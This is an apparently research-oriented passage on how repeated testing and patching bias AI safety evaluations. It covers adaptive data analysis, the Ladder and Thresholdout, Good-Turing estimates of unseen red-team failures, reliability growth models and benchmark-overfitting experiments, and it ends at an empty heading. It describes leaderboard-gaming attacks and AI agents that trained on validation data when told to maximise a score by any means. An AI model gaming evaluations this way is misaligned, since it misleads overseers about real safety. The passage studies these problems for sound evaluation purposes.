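Repeated testing can bias a score even if engineers never see individual test items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only total scores. Suppose an evaluator holds 300 transcripts that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, and a developer wants a monitor that can tell them apart. The developer submits 200 monitors that label each transcript at random. It learns only each monitor's overall accuracy, keeps those that scored above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote into a final monitor.

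The final monitor will be right about 68 percent of the time on the 300 transcripts but 50 percent of the time on new ones, the same as a coin flip. Each monitor the developer kept happened to agree with the experts on slightly more than half of the 300 transcripts, and the vote adds up these small chance advantages.

The Bonferroni correction does not detect this bias. A coin-flipping monitor fixed in advance would have about a one in five billion chance of scoring 68 percent. The correction multiplies that chance by 201, the number of tests the developer has run, and the result is still below one in ten million. The corrected result therefore looks like near-certain proof that the monitor works.

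The correction fails because it assumes that all 201 monitors were chosen in advance, but the last one depended on the earlier scores. Each of the other 200 could have scored above or below half, so there were up to 2²⁰⁰ possible final monitors, and the actual scores led to one that suited these particular transcripts. A valid correction has to cover every version the developer would have built if the results had been different. That is feasible only if the evaluator reveals so little that few versions are possible. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, takes this approach.

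### How fast the error can grow

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the mathematical study of this problem, now called adaptive data analysis. In the paper's setup, an evaluator holds *n* items drawn at random from a population. An analyst sends *k* queries, one at a time, and may base each on the answers so far. A query is a function that gives every possible item a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the function's average over the population. For a patched model, the function could be 1 for prompts that the current version answers unsafely and 0 for the rest, so the correct answer is that version's true failure rate.

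The usual way to answer a query is to report the average over the *n* items. How far that average can be from the true value depends on whether the analyst chose the queries in advance. The table gives the worst-case results from *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015), omitting constants. The last column shows the factor by which the error grows when the number of queries rises from 100 to 10,000.

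| Queries and answers | Items needed for error *a* | Error with *n* items | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries, plain averages | log *k* / *a*² | √(log *k* / *n*) | 1.4 |
| Adaptive queries, plain averages | *k* / *a*² | √(*k* / *n*) | 10 |
| Adaptive queries, private answers | √*k* / *a*² | *k*^(1/4) / √*n* | 3.2 |

For fixed queries, the chance that a single average is wrong by more than *a* is at most 2e^(−2*a*²*n*), so the chance that any of *k* averages is wrong by that much is at most *k* times that bound. A modest increase in *n* is enough to offset the factor *k*.

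With *k* adaptive queries and plain averages over the same *n* items, the worst-case error is √(*k*/*n*). Reusing all the items therefore gives no better guarantee than splitting them into *k* batches and using one batch per query, because each answer would then average *n*/*k* items and also have an error of about √(*k*/*n*).

The third row relies on differential privacy, a standard developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure meets it if replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible output by at most a small factor, e^ε. The simplest way to achieve this is to add random noise to each answer. This also limits overfitting, because answers that barely depend on any single item reveal little about the peculiarities of the sample. The protection also applies to anything the analyst does with the answers, including building the next patch.

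A rough calculation shows where the fourth root comes from. Suppose the evaluator adds noise of typical size *s* to each answer. One of the *n* test items can shift an average by at most 1/*n*, so each answer leaks about 1/(*sn*), and *k* answers leak about √*k*/(*sn*). The possible overfitting is about as large as this total. More noise therefore reduces overfitting but makes each answer less accurate, and the two errors balance when *s* is about *k*^(1/4)/√*n*.

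These results require the items to be independent random draws from the population the claim is about, so they don't apply to attacks a red team wrote by following its hunches. The third row also requires *k* to be well below *n*² and the analyst to have no access to the test items except through the private answers.

The number of queries may also matter less than the number of rounds, where each new round's queries are based on earlier results. Dwork and colleagues showed that *k* queries in *r* rounds need only about *r* log(*k*)/*a*² items. A team that tests 25 patches in each of four rounds, using the results so far to design the next 25, makes 100 queries. It needs roughly four times as many items as it would for 100 patches fixed in advance.

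Much slower methods can work with even fewer items. If the number of possible items, |*X*|, is finite, they need about √(log |*X*|) · log(*k*)/*a*³ items, which grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Lyu and Talwar (2024) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* that this is close to the best possible for any method whose answers are accurate for both the sample and the population. For methods that need to be accurate only for the population, a gap of about 1/*a* remains between the best known method and the proven limit.

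### How Thresholdout answers queries

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned the privacy idea into a practical procedure called Thresholdout. It uses two sets of items from the same population. The analyst can study the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through the procedure. For a safety team, the training set could be a collection of attacks that engineers may read. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for the number of times it will correct the analyst. Each query then goes as follows:

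1. The analyst submits a version, and the procedure computes its failure rate on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between the two rates with the threshold, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training set's rate, which the analyst could have worked out alone.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out rate with noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
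5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A version that fails on 2 percent of the training attacks and 3 percent of the held-out ones would usually get the answer "2 percent", which tells the analyst only that the two figures are close. A version that fails on 0 percent of the training attacks and 7 percent of the held-out ones would get an answer near 7 percent and use up one unit of the budget. Because the analyst learns so little when the figures are close, the procedure can answer a number of queries that is exponential in *n*, provided that the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than *n*².

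Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data with 10,000 training points, 10,000 held-out points and 10,000 attributes, none related to the labels. An analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. When the analyst reused the held-out set in the ordinary way, the classifier appeared to be over 63 percent accurate on it, though its true accuracy was 50 percent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were informative about the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

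Thresholdout suits safety claims less well. A 4-point threshold is too coarse to check a failure rate of 1 percent, and a tighter one needs far more held-out data. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 1.4 billion held-out items to keep 100 answers within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, on a budget of ten corrections. According to the paper, the values in its proof are not meant for direct use, and its experiments used looser ones. Engineers also write patches to fix failures in the training set, so the score there will often be too good, and a patching team would use up the budget quickly.

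### How the Ladder limits feedback

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a hidden test set. The organiser has to report only the best score so far, which is an easier job than scoring every entry accurately. Applied to failure rates, it works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, say one percentage point.
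2. For each new version, it computes the failure rate on the hidden items.
3. If the rate beats the current record by more than one step, it publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest step, as the record.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old record again.

Suppose the record is 6 percent. A patch that scores 5.4 percent gets the answer "6", and so does one that scores 9 percent. A patch that scores 4.7 percent gets "5". The team therefore can't accumulate small chance improvements as in the coin-flip attack. From 6 percent, the record can change at most five times, however many versions the team submits, so there are few enough possible sequences of answers to correct for all of them.

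With the right step size, the Ladder's error is at most about (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt show that the coin-flip attack can create an error of about √(*k*/*n*) when the organiser publishes nearly exact scores, as the competition site Kaggle did. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant has several accounts, the amount of data needed for the Ladder's protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

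In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) calculate the margins of error for a version that reveals even less, only whether each model beat the record. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven records, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. It grows because it has to cover every possible history, and there are about 14 million by the seventh record. If the developer had fixed all 50 submissions in advance, the margin would have been about 2.8 points for each.

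A stricter rule makes reused prompts as good as new ones for deciding whether a system passes. The evaluator reports only whether a version got through without a failure, and the team stops at the first pass. Until then the team has received the same answer every time, so the prompts can't have influenced its patches. The evaluator can again bound the risk of a false pass by counting the tests, and a single set of 528 prompts can serve for up to ten versions with a total risk below 5 percent. Dwork and colleagues use similar reasoning in a second procedure, SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no answers and limits the number of yeses. The team would need separate attacks to work on, though, because engineers can't learn what to repair from a "fail" result.

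### A limit on every efficient method

Better procedures cannot protect a reused test set indefinitely. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient method can use *n* items to answer slightly more than *n*³ adaptive queries accurately for every possible analyst. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). It also requires items detailed enough that the number of possible items grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

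The proof constructs an analyst who knows the population but not which *n* items the evaluator drew from it. The analyst uses fingerprinting codes, which publishers use to trace a pirated film to the customer who leaked it. About *n*² queries are enough to identify one item in the sample, and encryption ensures that the evaluator can use only what the queries reveal about its own items. After nearly *n* such rounds, or about *n*³ queries, the analyst knows almost the entire sample and can easily ask a question on which the sample is misleading.

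Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*² queries. Since adding noise already works for nearly that many, efficient methods can't do much better. For 1,000 items, *n*² is a million queries, and few patching campaigns would test close to that many versions. The limit matters more for automated systems that generate and score their own changes.

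### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems bound the most overfitting that any sequence of queries could cause, so they don't show that ordinary developers overfit badly. The hardness proofs assume an analyst who knows the true population and tries to expose the sample, whereas real engineers don't know the population and most are trying to make the model safer. Studies of heavily reused benchmarks have often found much less overfitting than the worst case allows.

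Researchers have proposed several reasons why repeated testing may cause little overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who act only when a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm on themselves. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful methods are usually short lists of familiar choices, which can hold little information about the test set. In their experiments, AI agents developed models using a validation set, and other agents that never saw the set could largely match the results from a 32-token description. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10 percent better on validation than on held-out data.

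The reassuring explanations may not carry over to safety testing. Developers usually report safety results by category, such as cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm, and a patch may achieve the best score so far in one category while scoring worse in another. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the Ladder's advantage shrinks as the number of criteria grows. If users may weight the criteria as they like, the number of test items needed rises with log *k* when there are a few criteria, but with √*k* once the number of criteria reaches about log *k*. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks using feedback on several criteria. In 95 percent of trials, on average, their entry ranked first on the reused test items but not on held-out ones, compared with 49 percent when the feedback was a single overall score. They did not determine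 how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

Red-teaming also gives developers far more information than the theorems about scores allow for. An engineer who reads the successful attacks can block all of them in one round, without the elaborate querying in Hardt and Ullman's proof. Bounds based on the number of queries don't show how well the repair works against other attacks.

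## What fixing known failures says about the failures that remain

When a developer patches every weakness a red team has found, the patched system's failure rate depends mostly on the weaknesses nobody has found yet. Replaying the old attacks doesn't measure these undiscovered weaknesses. The original test results contain some information about them, and engineers in other fields have worked out ways to use it.

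### What a replay can show

Replaying the attacks that prompted a patch tests whether the patch stops them. Software engineers treat this as one check among several. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) counts a security flaw as fully resolved only if the patched program builds, withstands ten runs of the original exploit, passes the project's existing tests, and passes the extra tests that the project's developers added. Repeating the exploit helps because some flaws show up only occasionally.

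Language models usually generate answers partly at random, so tests of them need repeated runs too. If an attack still works on 10 percent of tries after a patch, a single replay has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and ten replays have a 35 percent chance of all missing it.

A replay can also show an improvement when nothing has changed. Suppose 30 attacks succeeded in the original test, but each works only half the time. Replaying them on the unpatched model would produce about 15 successes, because the list contains only attacks that happened to work the first time. Developers can correct for this by replaying the attacks on both the unpatched and patched models.

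Even a careful replay covers only the attacks on the list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many evaluations report attack success with too little information about novelty and coverage, which makes it hard to tell a broad improvement from overfitting to a known set of attacks.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

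Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts on version 1, each drawn independently and at random from the attacks that the safety claim covers. Thirty succeed, a rate of 6 percent. Engineers sort the successes by the weakness they exploit and find 18 types. One type accounts for five successes, another for four, and five types for two each. The other 11 occur once each.

The engineers then fix all 18 types perfectly, so none of the 30 attacks succeeds when replayed. But 11 types appeared only once in 500 attempts, so there are probably others, about as rare, that did not appear at all. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of attempts, or 11/500 = 2.2 percent. Since version 2 fails only on types nobody has seen, 2.2 percent is also its expected failure rate.

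The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, describing work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). It doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common each one is. If type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* attempts is *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that *n* − 1 attempts all miss the type and the next one hits it. Summing over all types gives the expected chance that, after *n* − 1 attempts, the next one finds a new type.

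The estimate is rough for a test of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any mix of types, but with 500 attempts and 95 percent confidence, it only places the estimate within about 23 percentage points of the truth. A standard approximation for rare types is more useful, giving a standard error of √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice and *n* is the number of attempts. In the example, that is √21/500, or 0.9 percentage points, so the 95 percent range is about 0.4 to 4.0 percent.

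*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many machine-generated inputs to find flaws. It compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects and wants to know how many species are missing from the sample. In one campaign on an image-processing library, the "species" were paths through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

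The campaign also showed that the time since the last discovery is a poor guide to when to stop. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, the gap was only 31 seconds, even though new paths had become about ten times rarer. A red team that stops because it has found nothing new for a few days relies on the same unreliable signal.

### What breaks the estimate

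The Good-Turing estimate for a patched model depends heavily on how engineers define a type. If they treat each of the 30 successful prompts as its own type, all 30 types occur once and the estimate stays at 6 percent, which would be right if the patches blocked only those exact prompts. If they sort the prompts into a few broad types, such as "fiction" and "other languages", each type occurs several times and the estimate falls to zero. That would be right only if the patches stopped every attack that uses fiction or another language. Engineers therefore have to decide which attacks each patch stops before they can count the types, and they can't determine this from the original data.

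The remaining failure rate is higher if the fixes are imperfect. The 18 known types account for an estimated 3.8 points of version 1's 6 percent failure rate. If each patch stops only 80 percent of attacks of its type, 0.8 of those points remain, and version 2's expected failure rate is 3.0 percent.

Patches can also introduce new faults, which tests of version 1 cannot reveal. An instruction that makes a model suspicious of fiction might make it too trusting of requests that claim to be factual research. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a US National Research Council report on testing defence systems, says that ordinary software often does not become steadily more reliable during development, because corrections sometimes add defects. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which describes a model that goes through repeated rounds of attack and repair, collects new attacks on each version so that the tests can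 catch weaknesses that earlier updates introduced.

The estimate also fails when attackers change strategy, because it covers only the mix of attacks in the original test. Böhme notes the same limit for fuzzers, whose results apply only to inputs they can generate. Even within a single campaign, the estimate can be wrong if the attacker learns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias: the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer uses earlier results to choose its inputs. In Böhme's earlier study, the forecast ten minutes into the campaign was that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7 percent of the program's statements five minutes later. It had reached 83.3 percent, because it had learned how to get into a new part of the program. Skilled red-teamers learn too, so the number of types they have seen only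 once may understate what they will find next.

The estimate can also be too high. Safety training against 18 kinds of attack may well make a model better at resisting a nineteenth, in which case the true rate would be below 2.2 percent.

### Testing the patched system again

A fresh test measures the combined effect of all these things without anyone having to define a type. If none of 500 new, independent attempts on version 2 succeeds, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that version 2's failure rate is below about 0.6 percent, since (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Like the earlier figure of 299 clean attempts for a 1 percent threshold, this bound assumes a single planned test.

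Many published safety tests are too small for a bound this tight. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets of harmful prompts typically contain 100 to 500 items, and that some evaluations use as few as 40. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0 percent for 100 attempts and 7.2 percent for 40.

Even when a fresh test is possible, the Good-Turing estimate is useful for predicting how often the system will fail if the patches repaired only the weaknesses that engineers had seen. In the example, version 2 should then fail about 11 times in 500 new attempts. Thirty failures would suggest that the fixes were incomplete or had created new faults. No failures would suggest that the fixes had also stopped some attacks of unseen types, although the estimate is too rough to prove it.

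*ARES* (2026) reports a second round of this kind. ARES automatically finds and repairs weaknesses in a language model and in the reward model used to train it. Its attacks found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5 percent in the original model and 4.3 percent in the repaired one. This is much better evidence than a replay, though it covers only the kinds of attack that ARES produces. The remaining failures differed in kind from the earlier ones and often involved complex reasoning or debatably harmful requests. The researchers think removing them would make the model refuse too many harmless requests, so a developer may have good reason to stop before the rate reaches zero.

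### How engineers track systems they keep repairing

Weapons and aircraft engineers can't always start a new test after every repair, because a single trial may destroy a missile. They have developed methods, known as reliability growth, for combining results from a system they improve as they test it.

The methods began with a pattern that J. T. Duane reported in 1964. In tests of aircraft equipment, the logarithm of total failures rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of total test time. L. H. Crow later built a statistical model on this pattern, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it, so engineers often call it the Crow-AMSAA model. The expected number of failures by time *T* is *μT*^β, and the current failure rate is *μβT*^(β−1). If β is below 1, the system is improving.

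Suppose attackers succeed 10 times in their first 100 attempts on a model and 20 times in their first 400, as engineers patch it. Total successes have doubled while attempts have quadrupled, so β is 0.5. The average success rate over the campaign is 5 percent, but the current rate estimated from the statistical model is β times the average, or 2.5 percent. If the trend continued, the rate would reach 1 percent after a total of 2,500 attempts.

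The National Research Council panel accepts reliability growth models for planning tests and tracking progress if engineers check the assumptions, but doesn't support using them to predict future reliability without thorough validation. It expects that validation would regularly show the predictions failing beyond the very near future. The panel also points out that the Crow-AMSAA curve shows reliability improving continuously, even when nobody changes the system, whereas real systems improve in steps as engineers install fixes.

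The timing of repairs determines what engineers can estimate. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* distinguishes "test-fix-test", where they repair the system during the test, from "test-find-test", where they save the repairs for the end. Many programmes mix the two. With immediate repairs, the growth curve gives the system's *demonstrated* reliability at the end of the test. With delayed repairs, the system stays the same throughout the test, and engineers then calculate a *projected* reliability that includes the expected benefit of repairs they have not yet tested.

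Engineers project a system's reliability after repairs by assigning each repair a fix-effectiveness factor, an estimate of the share of that failure mode's failures that the repair will remove. Snyder, Fregeau and Spalding (2014) give an example from a missile programme in *Discrete Reliability Projection*. The missile failed in 11 of 27 trials, in seven different ways, so it worked 59 percent of the time. Engineers judged that their repairs would be 70 to 95 percent effective. Even with a repair for every known fault, the projected reliability was 82 percent.

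Most of the remaining 18 points come from faults that had not yet appeared. According to the model, the incompletely repaired faults would cause a failure in about 3.5 percent of trials, and unseen faults in about 15 percent. The Good-Turing estimate for unseen faults is similar, at 18.5 percent (5/27, since five of the seven kinds of fault occurred only once). The projection would have been 93 percent if the engineers had assumed that no other faults existed, and 100 percent if they had also assumed perfect repairs.

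Snyder and colleagues also show how to handle a fix made partway through a test. A missile succeeded in 8 of 11 trials before a repair and 10 of 13 after it. They calculate that, with the repair in place from the start, it would have succeeded in about 9.06 of the first 11. They then pool the two parts and estimate reliability at 79 percent, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 65 to 90 percent, narrower than the interval for either part alone.

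That calculation assumes the repair was completely effective, so the narrower interval doesn't account for any doubt about the repair. This assumption may be reasonable when a part breaks and engineers understand why. In a safety evaluation, whether the patch works is usually the main question, so the developer can't assume that it does and then count the assumption as evidence. The National Research Council panel likewise says that fix-effectiveness factors are subjective, which limits how far a projection can demonstrate that a system meets its requirement, and that engineers may need a dedicated confirmatory test.

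Growth models also generally assume that only the repairs change between tests. The panel gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold, then test in the heat. Its measured reliability may fall even though it now has fewer faults. A red team that moves from single prompts to long conversations also changes the test conditions.

### Reliability growth in AI systems

Researchers have applied these methods to AI, mostly to self-driving cars. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the Crow-AMSAA model to estimate how many test miles the cars need. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when cars under test in California left autonomous mode. The number of these events per mile fell by about 7 percent a month at Cruise and 14 percent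 at Pony AI. Zoox showed no improvement, and Waymo's apparent 2 percent monthly decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

Pan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly attacked and retrained an image classifier, then fitted growth models to its errors. They argue that engineers can treat retraining or a policy change as a repair, and that the same methods would work for language-model agents given records that link each failure to the system version and the amount of use, such as the number of tool calls. Public lists of AI incidents don't record how much use produced the failures, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them.

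A developer could collect most of this during red-teaming by logging every attempt, the version it targeted and the type of weakness behind each success. But the resulting curve might not fall to zero. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) notes that traditional models assume software approaches perfect reliability with endless testing, which may not hold for AI. It describes a 1990 model that adds a constant failure rate to a declining one, which might suit an AI system with some weaknesses that patching can't remove.

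### Comparing rates before and after a patch

Developers often summarise a patch by comparing two attack success rates, such as 6 percent before and 1 percent after. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons often fail to support the claims based on them, including claims that a mitigation has made a system safer. In their account, a comparison is meaningful when it has both conceptual coherence (the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing) and measurement validity (each rate accurately measures its quantity).

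A threat model defines what a success rate measures. It specifies what counts as a success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under, including their knowledge and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates that measure different things to judging two treatments by three-year survival for one and two-year survival for the other. They found this problem in a published comparison of two methods of getting round a model's safeguards. The method that scored 89 percent had 392 chances to get a harmful answer to each request, while the method that scored 31 percent had one. In their own experiment, repeating harmful requests up to 50 times, with no special technique, worked for 83 percent of the requests on one of the Llama 2 models.

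Replaying old attacks after a patch fails the coherence condition in a less obvious way. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed against the system under test, from transfer attacks, developed against a different system. The attacks that succeeded before the patch were direct attacks on version 1, but they become transfer attacks when the developer replays them on version 2. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the patch with the effect of giving attackers no chance to adapt to it. Real attackers will be able to work on version 2 directly.

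The measured effect of a patch can depend on how many tries attackers get, even if that number is the same before and after the patch. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings, such as temperature, that control how random a model's answers are, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness. A patch that made answers less random could therefore lower the success rate of attackers who try many times while barely changing it for those who try once. A developer who reported only one of these rates would leave out part of the patch's effect.

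Measurement validity fails if an automated judge makes different errors on the versions before and after a patch, as in the first section's example. Answer length may be one cause, since Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured attack success falls as models give longer answers. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system. To do this for a patch, experts could label a random sample of answers from each version and compare their labels with the judge's.

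To compare the two versions fairly, a developer can test both on new prompts drawn from the same pool, using the same scoring rule and number of tries. If the claim covers attackers who adapt, the red team also needs as much time to study version 2 as it had with version 1.

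## Experiments on how far reused test sets mislead

Machine learning researchers have measured how much reusing a test set distorts the results of ability benchmarks. In some experiments the distortion was too small to matter, and in others the wrong model came first in nearly every trial.

### Old benchmarks that held up

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both by following the original procedures, then ran existing classifiers on them. If developers had been fitting their classifiers to the old test images, the improvements of those years should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. Bertran and colleagues recount that accuracy dropped noticeably but the improvements largely carried over. So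 overfitting to the old images was probably not the main cause of the drop.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants can adjust their models after each score on a public leaderboard, but a separate set of data decides the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting in most competitions.

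Both studies are reassuring for someone who wants to know which of two classifiers is better. But a safety claim usually concerns how often a system fails, and that rate changed on the new photographs. If every system's failure rate rose from 1 percent on old prompts to 5 percent on new ones, the ranking would stay the same, but safety claims based on the 1 percent rate would no longer hold.

Later work on tuning found more overfitting. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large body of experiments in which developers had adjusted a model's settings to raise a validation score. According to Bertran and colleagues, they found that overfitting was common and usually mild, but occasionally bad enough that the tuned settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

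### The compression test

Bertran and colleagues tested their explanation for this good record, that successful models rest on a few familiar choices. They used AI agents, because a fresh agent knows nothing of an earlier agent's work except what its instructions contain. The test had four steps:

1. An "explorer" agent edited code, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds.
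2. A second agent read the record of this work and summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A "reproducer" agent received the summary and the training data, but not the explorer's code, its record or the validation set. It then built its own model.
4. The researchers compared the two models' validation scores.

If a reproducer with so little information does as well as the explorer, the explorer's success probably came from choices that would work on other data too.

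The researchers ran the test on eight tasks, including image recognition, text prediction and a reward model trained on human preferences. With 32-token summaries, reproducers came within 5 percent of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 saved models. In one run, the explorer made about 30 unusual choices in building a small language model. A 16-token summary was enough to reproduce that model's performance, but an eight-token summary left out details such as the batch size, and performance fell sharply. Without a summary, reproducers only matched the explorer's first round, so the summaries did improve their results.

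The explorers' scores on a held-out set that no agent had seen also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight tasks. This is stronger evidence than the paper's theorem about short summaries, which gives wide margins and covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. For a summary of *B* tokens from a vocabulary of size |*V*|, and *n* validation items, the margin at 95 percent confidence is √(((*B* + 1) ln |*V*| + ln 40) / (2*n*)). With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 5,000 items, that is 19 percentage points.

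Bertran and colleagues also applied the test to the runs in which they pushed explorers to overfit. They let the explorers read the validation examples, and for several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Explorers often responded by training on the validation examples. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match any of the 38 badly overfitted models, and they also fell short on 6 of the other 64. The test therefore caught every badly overfitted model with a few false alarms, though such severe overfitting is presumably the easiest to catch.

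A safety team could try something similar on a patch. An engineer who had never seen the attacks would get a one-sentence description of the patch, such as "refuse harmful requests in every language", and rebuild it from that. If the rebuilt patch stopped far fewer of the old attacks than the original, the original probably depended on details of those attacks.

### When several scores count

Allouah and Duchi's theorem, introduced in an earlier section, shows that reusing a test set becomes riskier when users weight several criteria as they like. This is because a model with a mediocre average may still be the best so far for a user who cares mostly about translation. Each new best result reveals a little more about the hidden test items, and with more criteria, more submissions can be best for some user. The required test set size therefore grows exponentially with the number of criteria,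 up to the limit given earlier. Allouah and Duchi also proved that the worst case stays about as bad if the leaderboard names only the leading model, without scores.

For their attacks on four benchmarks, they used existing models' archived scores on each question. For each benchmark they picked two models and created thousands of "routers", programs that randomly send each question to one model or the other. They submitted the routers to a simulated leaderboard, kept those that did well according to its feedback, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. The method is similar to the coin-flip attack on a monitor described earlier.

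The attackers got one of two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard published a router's overall result only when that result set a record. With task scores, it published a router's result on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The table covers 250 trials per benchmark. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table shows the gap that one trial in ten exceeded. A false winner is a final router that beat or tied every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

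| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Score gap in points, task scores | Score gap in points, single score | False winners, task scores | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

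No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every first place on the leaderboard was false. The reason task scores help an attacker is clearest on HELM Lite. With task scores, the leaderboard published results for about 13,000 of the random routers in an average trial, but with a single score it published almost none, because random routers rarely beat the existing record.

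Publishing only clear improvements reduced the number of false winners but still left many. On HELM Capabilities, Allouah and Duchi published a router's results only if it beat all earlier submissions by more than half a point under some weighting of the tasks. Publishing task scores still produced a false winner in 67 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent when they published a single score with the same margin. Much larger margins also hid real improvements.

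The attackers made 32,768 submissions in each trial (2,048 for LiveBench), so these rates don't predict how often an honest developer would be misled.

### Picking the best of several versions

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the bias from reporting only the best of several versions, the same bias calculated for patches in an earlier section. They simulated testing equally good versions, each with a true accuracy of about 60 percent, on 500 questions. On average, the best of three scored 1.5 percentage points too high, the best of ten 3.1 points and the best of fifty 4.0 points. When one team reported the best of fifty versions and another the best of three, the first team appeared to have the better system in 94 percent of comparisons. In a related simulation, an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval around the best of fifty scores contained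 the true value only 49 percent of the time.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Each search ended with six or ten candidate prompts, which they scored on more than 1,100 questions that the search had not used. The top score was off by an average of 0.22 points as an estimate of the accuracy to expect on new questions when choosing the top-scoring prompt. It was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's main reference value, depending on the subject and search method, but that value assumes a developer who picks among the candidates partly at random, so much of the gap could come from the different selection rule.

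If the candidates had been equally good, as in the simulation, the error on a test of that size would probably have been between 1 and 2 points. The real prompts presumably differed in quality or led to very similar answers, and either would reduce the error due to luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomized experiments, likewise finds that it is largest when samples are small and the options are nearly tied, and small when one option is clearly better.

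### Harnesses tuned to a benchmark

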